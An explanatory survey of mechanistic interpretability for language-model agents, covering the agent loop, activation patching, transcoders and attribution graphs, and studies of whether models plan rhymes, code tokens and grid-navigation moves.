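# Circuit-level analysis of language-model agents: planning, tool use, memory and goals

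## What is a language-model agent, and what counts as one of its circuits?

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. The model writes an action, such as a command or a web search. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Coding assistants and web-browsing assistants work this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the program that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of state.

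Circuit-level analysis studies the model part of an agent. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A circuit is a set of connected parts inside the model that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a text. An agent's log shows which commands it ran, but not the computation that led the model to write one command rather than another, and the model's own written explanation of that computation may be wrong.

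### One request, from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, tool descriptions, permission rules, a note of the current folder and, at the end, the request. The fixed text around the request is the scaffold.

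The model's first output is usually a tool call, which is structured text that names an external function and its arguments. Here the function is the command shell, and the arguments are a command that prints the README and the folder in which to run it. Codex runs the command on the user's machine, appends the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model. More calls may follow, including one that edits the file. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message reporting that the diagram is in place. The full sequence of outputs, actions and observations is a run, which papers often call a trajectory. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

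Work happens in three places during a run. The first is the model, where a forward pass (one computation through all the layers) predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Writing even a short shell command takes several forward passes, one per token.

Only the text changes between passes, by getting longer. Codex sends the complete conversation with every request and doesn't rely on state stored by the provider. The provider can save a good deal of computation by caching the model's internal activations for the unchanged part of the prompt. The model could recompute these cached activations from the tokens. Later positions can still use the activations, so a state that forms at one token can affect a much later token without ever appearing as a word.

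The third place is the outside software, which executes commands, changes files and, once the conversation exceeds a length limit, replaces its history with a shorter version. One item in Codex's shortened history is encrypted, so a researcher outside OpenAI cannot inspect everything that carries over. The model has no access to outside events until they come back as input. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues point out in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that identical internal computations can lead to different outcomes if a website has changed in the meantime.

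### Inside one forward pass

The model turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. That vector is the start of the residual stream, which runs through all the layers at each token position. A layer does not overwrite the stream. It reads the current vector, computes something and adds the result:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is that layer's computation. The final vector is the original token vector plus what each layer added, so researchers can ask how much a single component contributed. A last matrix multiplication converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

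Attention heads and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, called its attention pattern, and copies over a transformed version of the information there. Selecting the positions and determining what information to copy from them are separable jobs. Feed-forward layers transform the information already at each position, one position at a time.

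The textbook example of a circuit uses two attention heads. Suppose a story contains "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses those records to find the position that followed the first "Aunt" and copies "Sally" forward as the prediction. A person can state this small algorithm in full, which is the standard that circuit analysis aims for.

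Larger circuits are harder to describe, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor building blocks. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space, nearly at right angles to the others. In this literature, a feature is either such a direction or a unit that a separate tool has learned to associate with a concept.

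### Tools for reading and changing activations

The logit lens applies the model's final decoding step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to list the tokens that would be most likely if the model stopped there. These lists are sensible at late layers but often gibberish at early ones. This has led to refinements such as the Jacobian lens, which identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

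A probe is a small classifier. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the activations at one layer and train the probe to predict the labels from those activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the labels, but the model may not use it. A powerful enough probe may also have learned the task by itself.

Researchers use ablation to test whether a behaviour depends on a component. They zero out a head, a layer or a feature and check whether the behaviour persists. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations during a forward pass. A common way to compute this vector is to take the average activation on prompts that produce a behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that do not. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one input's forward pass into another's and measure how the output changes.

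Sparse autoencoders address superposition by expanding an activation x into a much longer list of feature values c, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilding an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The resulting features are often easy to name, but the set is not unique. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

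A transcoder is designed much like a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output through a sparse list of features. Transcoders are better suited to circuit analysis because they imitate what the layer does to an activation, whereas sparse autoencoders describe what an activation contains.

### A patching example with invented numbers

Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, begins a tool call with one special token, so the first token the model writes shows whether it has chosen to call a tool or answer in prose. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build pairs of prompts that differ in a single verb. The model calls a tool when asked to "write" a function and replies in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The "write" prompt is the clean prompt, and the "discuss"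 prompt is the corrupt one.

To patch an activation, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupt prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual. The logits below are invented for illustration.

| Forward pass | Tool-call logit | Text logit | Difference | Recovery |
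|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write" prompt, untouched | 7.0 | 3.0 | +4.0 | 1 |
| "Discuss" prompt, untouched | 2.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| "Discuss" prompt, patched at the last position | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 0.75 |
| "Discuss" prompt, patched at a word in the task | 2.2 | 5.8 | −3.6 | 0.05 |

Recovery is the share of the gap between the two untouched passes that the patch closes:

(patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

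For the last position this is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75. The activation there carries most of the difference between the two prompts, while the activation at the task word carries almost none.

The recovery score depends on the metric. If these two tokens were the only options, their logits would give the tool call a probability of 0.98 on the clean prompt, 0.02 on the corrupt one and 0.88 after the successful patch, a recovery of about 0.90. A metric that records only which token has the higher logit would show complete recovery. The score also depends on the choice of prompts, the way they are corrupted and the size of the patched piece, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026).

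The choice of where to patch needs the same care. Just before the output, everything the model is about to write passes through the last position, so a patch there is almost guaranteed to score high. Researchers learn more by patching every layer and position in turn, which shows where the difference enters and when it moves. The reverse patch, from the corrupt prompt into the clean one, tests whether the clean behaviour depends on that activation. Neither direction shows which heads and features produced the activation.

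### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is an attempt to answer that last question for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

They first replace the feed-forward layers with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. They trained these transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features for Haiku. With its feed-forward layers replaced, the small model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

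A stand-in whose output differs from the original model's half the time is a weak basis for explaining that model, so the researchers next make the outputs match exactly on the one prompt under study. At every layer and position, they add an "error node" equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoders' output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The resulting match isn't evidence of understanding because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

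With the nonlinear parts frozen or replaced, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is how active the source is and w(s→t) adds up every linear route between them, through the residual stream and through the frozen heads. A source with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the target's input. The incoming edges of a feature sum to its total input, before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active.

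Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They compute how strongly each node influences the output along all paths, direct and indirect, and drop the nodes with little influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain. People then group similar features and name the groups by hand, because no automatic method did this well enough to replace them.

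In one example, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the made-up acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features for the whole string.

The graph is so far a hypothesis about the stand-in, and the last step tests it in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues set the "Digital" features to the negative of their normal values, the features that promote "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted. Across many feature pairs, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the upstream feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers.

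Later transcoders do somewhat better. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902, the share of input to the important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score, the share of influence carried by whole paths from prompt to output that avoid error nodes, was 0.617, so more than a third of that influence still passes through nodes that nobody can interpret.

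Freezing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" and omits the key step, which is matching "Aunt" with the earlier "Aunt". This gap probably matters more for agents than for the short prompts on which researchers developed the method, because an agent's prompt consists largely of tool descriptions and earlier results, and much of the agent's work is finding the right item among them.

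The tools are widely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for open-weight models and cautioned that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Other groups have adapted the method, often on a smaller scale. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, kept only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes per graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version with a separate transcoder for each layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that also takes images.

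### Three grades of evidence

Evidence about a model's internals comes in three strengths. The weakest is readout evidence, where researchers can read a piece of information from the activations, usually with a probe or a lens. Next is intervention evidence, where researchers change an activation and the behaviour changes, as in steering, ablation and patching. The strongest is a traced path, where researchers have followed the computation from input to output through named components or features and tested the links between them.

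*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show how little each result establishes by itself. If a probe predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it, because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that holds for the conditions tested. It does not show that the refusal mechanism has been found, or that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model. The same caution applies in part to traced paths. Ablating a circuit shows that the behaviour depends on it for the prompts tested, but a different set of components might have passed the same test.

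Many studies described as mechanistic offer only readout or intervention evidence. According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers repeatedly report correlations in causal language. Lin and Liu read ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, and eight wholly or partly used a performance score in place of such a statement. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section. Both samples were small and hand-picked, and the coders of the larger one worked from abstracts and basic details, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is across the field. These critics are still right that showing an intervention works does not explain why it works.

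There is even less evidence for agents. Van Duijn and colleagues tabulated the evidence for abilities such as world models and self-knowledge, and found that representational and mechanistic evidence for agents was mostly missing.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, November 2026) provides the readout and intervention grades of evidence about a web agent's errors, but does not trace the path that produces them. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model. At each step it had a list of the actions possible on the page, and in 32.6% of 2,071 actions it named one that was not on the list, often a search box that did not exist. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Steering along a probe direction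 corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. Both results are useful in practice, but the best intervention on particular heads and feed-forward layers fixed only 8.9% of the errors, and the steering vector lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. The study covered only the choice of one action at a time, which is much simpler to explain than a whole run.

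## Do models plan words ahead before they write them?

A model that writes one token at a time may work out each token only on reaching it, or it may already represent a later token and choose the earlier ones to fit. Rhyming verse is a good test of the difference, because the end of the first line restricts the end of the second while the words in between are free. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, gave the model this first line:

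*He saw a carrot and had to grab it,*

Haiku continued:

*His hunger was like a starving rabbit*

The researchers traced an attribution graph back from "rabbit" and found that important features were active on the line break before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted that word at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining at the last position to favour "rabbit".

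When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to a starving rabbit. A second graph, traced back from the word "like", shows that the comparison disappeared because the "rabbit" features had been promoting features for comparisons. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, injection worked only at the line break.

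The researchers traced this path and supported it with interventions, and most later work on the question starts from their result. The evidence is narrow, though, because they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed some features or Haiku sometimes improvises. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce the result because Haiku's weights are closed.

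### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* builds on the Haiku result to define latent planning, which requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular token or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write preceding text that makes the later token or concept fit.

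Earlier studies often trained a probe to predict a later token and treated success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Because the sequence is predictable, a probe on the model's activations at 4 could correctly predict that 10 is three numbers away. But the model only needs to add two to the last number, so no representation of 10 has to influence how it writes 6 or 8.

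Forward planning can also occur without the planned word affecting the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may form at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" two words later. It probably doesn't cause the model to write "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital.

### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested the definition on sentences in which a function word depends on the word after it. In the first task, a model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an", it needs some information about the noun. In the second task, the model has to state how many dogs are left, so the answer 1 requires "is" and larger numbers require "are". The third task uses the Spanish articles "el" and "la". Hanna and Ameisen ran five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters,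 and used transcoders to build an attribution graph for each sentence.

All five models produced "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the dog puzzles, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog", so not knowing the answer doesn't fully explain the failures.

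In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed into features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default.

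The "accountant" feature affects "an" largely through other features, not just directly through the output weights. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, leaving only the direct route, the effect became much weaker. The Spanish task was less successful, but the English results meet both conditions for planning one word ahead.

### Whole lines of verse

Couplets require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme for about 60% of them. They then weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning.

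The test for backward planning used the second lines that the models wrote while steered towards a new rhyme, with the last word removed. If a model had planned such a line around the new rhyme, the line should lead to that rhyme more often than the original line does. With steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. The attribution graphs suggest that the model writes most of the line without using the rhyme, then attends back to the first line near the end and retrieves the sound.

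Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme to another by adding a vector at a single token. Except in the weakest models, steered lines ended in the target rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed. They also tested backward planning, where a planned rhyme influences the words before it. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words leading up to it had made it more likely. In a question-answering test, steering at the end of the question towards a noun that begins with a consonant also shifted the article in the answer from "an" towards "a".

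The two studies' tests differ in difficulty. A line can pass the fill-in test if only its last few words prepare the rhyme, as in "sun and rain". Shifting how often a model writes "an" is also easier than getting the article right in most cases. Details in both studies suggest that models prepare a short distance ahead. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets, and these heads mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found occasional features in the larger Qwen models that set up a short phrase such as "in the night". There is little evidence that open models compose a whole line towards its last word, as Haiku seemed to.

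### Where the plan is stored

In Haiku, the plan for the rhyme was held at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for similar planning positions in three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They call a position a causally active planning site if replacing its activation with one from a prompt with a different rhyme makes the model write that rhyme instead.

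At the line break, Ma and Rui's probe could predict the rhyming word, on average eight tokens away, far better than a similar probe could predict eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. This signal was stronger in larger models in all three families. These results looked promising, but the patching results were very different. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations of all layers at one position.

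| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information stored at the line break. In its early layers, patching at the rhyme word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30, that effect dropped sharply and patching at the line break became effective instead, changing 63% of the rhymes at its peak in layer 33. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break, and patching only the path through them still changed 57% of the rhymes. These numbers are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts. In the other models, the probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but patching there changed almost nothing.

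The high figures for the rhyme word are weak evidence of planning. Some of Ma and Rui's successful patches were in the first three layers, where the activation is still close to the word the model has just read. Such a patch is almost the same as editing the prompt, and it would work just as well on a model that retrieves the sound only when it produces the rhyme. This also weakens the case for planning in every model that Maar and colleagues tested, since their steering on the last word usually worked in the lower layers. Steering on the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone cannot explain this, since the effect was not pronounced in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

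*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a stress test using openly available cross-layer transcoders, found even less evidence of planning. When the researchers steered open models throughout the second line, the injected word came first in 1,540 of the 1,545 lines that contained it, and the steering never redirected the rhyme. Features that looked like plans for a word therefore prompted the models to write it immediately. The test only covers plans visible through features that make a model write a rhyme word, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form.

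### Planning and improvising in code

Writing a program is closer to an agent's work than writing verse is, because a program has its own long-range constraints. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B on short Python exercises in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that promote a token the model will write later. They counted a case as planning only if suppressing such a feature early on changed the next token, changed at least one token on the way to the later one and removed the later token from the output. If the feature mattered only immediately before the token it promotes, they classed the case as improvisation.

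In one exercise, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by the second item. The usual solution passes the sorting function an extra argument containing `x[1]`, which means the second item because Python counts from zero. A feature for the "1" was already active when Gemma was about to write the comma before that argument. When researchers suppressed the feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The comma depended on the "1" much as "an" depends on "accountant", but the "1" comes several tokens after the comma.

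The same model did not plan the carrot couplet, for which it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where features for sound combined with features for compulsion, which came from "had to grab".

Nainani and colleagues ran their procedure on 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned model could solve. It labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave neither label to the other 36. The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. It also often planned, but sometimes towards the wrong token. In one exercise it had features for both a correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right formula. The researchers conclude that tuning refines planning that already exists. This is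 plausible, but the base model may have failed more of the planning exercises because they were harder, and 13 is a small sample.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training might matter more for agents. During ordinary pretraining, the model always receives the correct next word, so a badly chosen "a" doesn't affect the rest of the sentence. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs must continue from the words it has already chosen, so it may face more pressure to plan. Their experiments did not test this.

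### How far ahead the information reaches

Some researchers have measured how much a model's activations reveal about text much further on. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small GPT-style models and compressed their activations into a limited set of codes. They then measured the mutual information between the code A for the prompt and the code B for the activation that determines a later token:

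I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the two codes are independent, and it grows as knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. How far ahead the information reaches depends on the task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the value declined steadily, and ten tokens ahead it was about a fifth of the value for the next token. It did not decline steadily for a puzzle in which the model reads a shuffled list of connections and writes a path between two points. On the shorter puzzles, the prompt's code was more informative about the second intermediate point than about the first.

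Each puzzle had two correct paths. After ordinary next-token training, the models' activations also carried information about the correct path they did not write. They carried 7.6 times as much information about this path as about a wrong one in the shorter puzzles, and 1.45 times as much in the longer ones. This measure is correlational, so it cannot show whether the models weighed both paths. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), the activations may instead encode relations in the environment, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the alternative by itself.

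In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the break just before it. One method copied the activations into an almost empty prompt and let the model continue. Another converted them into the internal representation of a separate text-generating model. The methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 respectively on a similarity scale where unrelated text scored 0.20 and a fresh continuation from the full context scored 0.82. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, so the activations were about as useful for reconstructing the paragraph as its first five tokens.

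Reconstructing an outline of the entire answer worked less well, recovering the general subject but few details. In Gemma-2-9B, the next paragraph's topic was barely detectable before the paragraph break. Average similarity to that topic rose from 0.12 before the break to 0.48 at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information, a standard that the counting example undermines. If the request names the next topic, for example, the activations may contain it only because the model has just retrieved it from the request.

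### Preparation as a by-product

Activations could contain information about later text even if the model does not plan ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways this could happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

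They separated the two by changing how models learn. If L_i is the prediction error at position i, ordinary training adjusts the computation at that position to reduce

L_i + L_(i+1) + … + L_n

Their "myopic" training keeps only L_i. Later positions can still read the earlier activations, but training doesn't reward the model for preparing them for that use. Any drop in performance therefore measures pre-caching.

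On an artificial task designed to require preparation, the myopic models failed almost completely. On ordinary text, they did nearly as well as normally trained models. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of earlier text without deliberate preparation. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased.

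*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found evidence for both sides. Tiny models trained on children's stories did much worse with myopic training, with an error of 3.29 compared with 2.53 under ordinary training, although they still learned simple grammar. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained a linear decoder to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one and checked which features it relied on. Features that mainly affect later predictions contributed less to the decoder's output than features that mainly affect the next token, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

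These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish pre-caching from planning. The early attention head in the "Aunt Sally" circuit prepares information for a later head, but the model has not planned a word. Any gap between normal and myopic training may come largely from such preparation. The "accountant" feature, by contrast, meets Hanna and Ameisen's causal definition of planning, but it also immediately helps predict "an", so it is compatible with breadcrumbs too.

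The line-break sites in Haiku and Gemma-3-27B are stronger evidence against breadcrumbs as a complete explanation. A rhyme stored there changes a word several tokens later but probably does little to help predict how the line begins. Still, patching and steering show what a trained model uses, but they don't show which part of the training signal produced it. A direct test would be to train a model of that size myopically and check whether the site still forms.

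## Do agents hold a map and a plan of several actions?

To walk to a goal, an agent needs information about its own position, the goal's position and the moves between them, and researchers can check whether each is correct. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model moved through small text grids, and the researchers tried to decode a map and a sequence of upcoming moves from its activations.

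### Walking through a text grid

Each prompt shows the whole grid as rows of symbols, with one token per cell: `#` for a wall, `_` for open floor, `A` for the agent and `G` for the goal. The model is instructed to choose one move (up, down, left or right) and to use as few steps as possible. The software carries out the move and sends back the new grid.

The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and from open rooms to mazes, and ran the agent ten times on each. They found the optimal moves with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A move is optimal if it starts a shortest path from the agent's current cell, so moves after a mistake can still be optimal. Per-action accuracy is the percentage of moves in a run that are optimal.

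Accuracy fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 67% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In a second layout, which had no door, the agent still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A third layout had two equally short paths with a key on one of them. The agent collected that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key.

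Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting. The prompt may also contribute, since it explains at length how keys open doors. In either case, the key's influence on the agent's behaviour doesn't by itself show that the agent represents the key as a goal.

### Decoding the map

The probes read activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason, and at the last three tokens before it writes its move. These tokens are formatting markers, not cells of the grid. The map probe takes the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts whether that cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lies outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produces a decoded map, which the researchers call a cognitive map.

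Before the model began reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer labelled about 70% of cells correctly, and 76% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe labelled 39% correctly on the same grids. Random guessing among the five labels would be right 20% of the time. The more powerful probe may be computing some of the labels itself rather than reading them from the model. Testing it on an untrained copy of the model would help to settle this.

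The probe was good at finding the agent and the goal, but it often gave the same label to neighbouring cells. Even on the largest grids, its best guess for either position was on average less than two steps off. It was much worse at finding walls.

The following small example, with invented numbers, shows how a mistake can fit a decoded map.

```
True grid            Decoded map
  0 1 2 3 4            0 1 2 3 4
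0 # # # # #          0 # # # # #
1 # _ G _ #          1 # _ G G #
2 # _ _ _ #          2 # _ _ _ #
3 # _ A _ #          3 # _ A _ #
4 # # # # #          4 # # # # #
```

The probe labels two cells as the goal, the true one in column 2 (probability 0.6) and its neighbour in column 3 (probability 0.7). Its recall is 100% because it labels the only real goal, but its precision is 50% because one of its two labels is wrong. To get a single goal, the researchers pick the cell with the highest probability, which here is the wrong one.

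Suppose the agent now moves right. This is a mistake on the true grid, because the goal was two steps straight up and is now three steps away. But on the decoded map, the goal was two steps up and one to the right, so moving right is as good as moving up.

On average, 58% of the agent's non-optimal moves were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37% in mazes to 88% in nearly open grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but on 15×15 grids, 61% of the moves that did not fit the decoded map were optimal on the true grid, and the decoded map and the true grid each accounted for about 79% of all moves. A map with a slightly misplaced goal will also make some mistakes look sensible by chance, so the 58% would be more informative if compared with the figure for a randomly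 blurred map.

When the researchers also allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. This is partly guaranteed, since every extra candidate can make more moves count as optimal.

### Decoding the next moves

A separate probe predicts the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it can't base later predictions on earlier ones. The researchers counted the first N predictions as correct only if all of them matched the agent's actual moves, which random guessing would achieve with probability 0.25^N.

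The best probe correctly predicted the next move 66% of the time using activations from after reasoning, compared with 42% using activations from before reasoning and 25% by chance. Activations from before reasoning were more informative about the first five moves. The probe got all five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance.

This baseline is easy to beat because routes often run straight for several cells. Guessing "up" five times in a row therefore succeeds more often than making five independent guesses. The agent also reasoned again from a new prompt before every move, so, as in the counting example, the activations may help predict later moves that the model has not chosen yet.

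Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studying the same model on one fixed 9×9 grid with a key and a door. They tested their probes on combinations of position, key and door that were left out of the probes' training data. The table shows how written reasoning changed what probes could decode in the two studies.

| What the probe predicts | Study | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
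|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell | Arghal and colleagues | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | Arghal and colleagues | 42% | 66% |
| Whether the agent has the key | Okcu and colleagues | 100% | 90% |
| Agent's exact cell | Okcu and colleagues | 35% | 13% |
| Agent's cell, to within one step | Okcu and colleagues | 96% | 61% |

In both studies the map became harder to read as the model reasoned. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from describing its surroundings to choosing a move. The map may be less useful by then. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. By the end, the forced choice always matched the move the model went on to make. A probe predicts this move only 66% of the time, so either the probe misses much of the information about the move, or the model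 takes the answer from earlier tokens that the probe doesn't read.

### Does the model use the map?

Probing alone does not show that the model uses the map. The model may have little need for a map at the end of the prompt, because each cell has its own token, which later positions can attend to directly.

Arghal and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and in the best move. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where the probes had found the map. Patching every layer at once did change the move, either at the grid's tokens or just before the action. This provides little evidence about whether the model uses a map, because patching the grid's tokens is almost the same as editing the prompt, and patching just before the action copies a choice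 that the model has already made. Ma and Rui found the same mismatch between probing and patching for rhymes at the line break.

Okcu and colleagues edited activations at up to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far. Steering towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no better than adding a random vector of the same size. Replacing all the activations at one layer with those from a different decision redirected at most 20.8% of choices.

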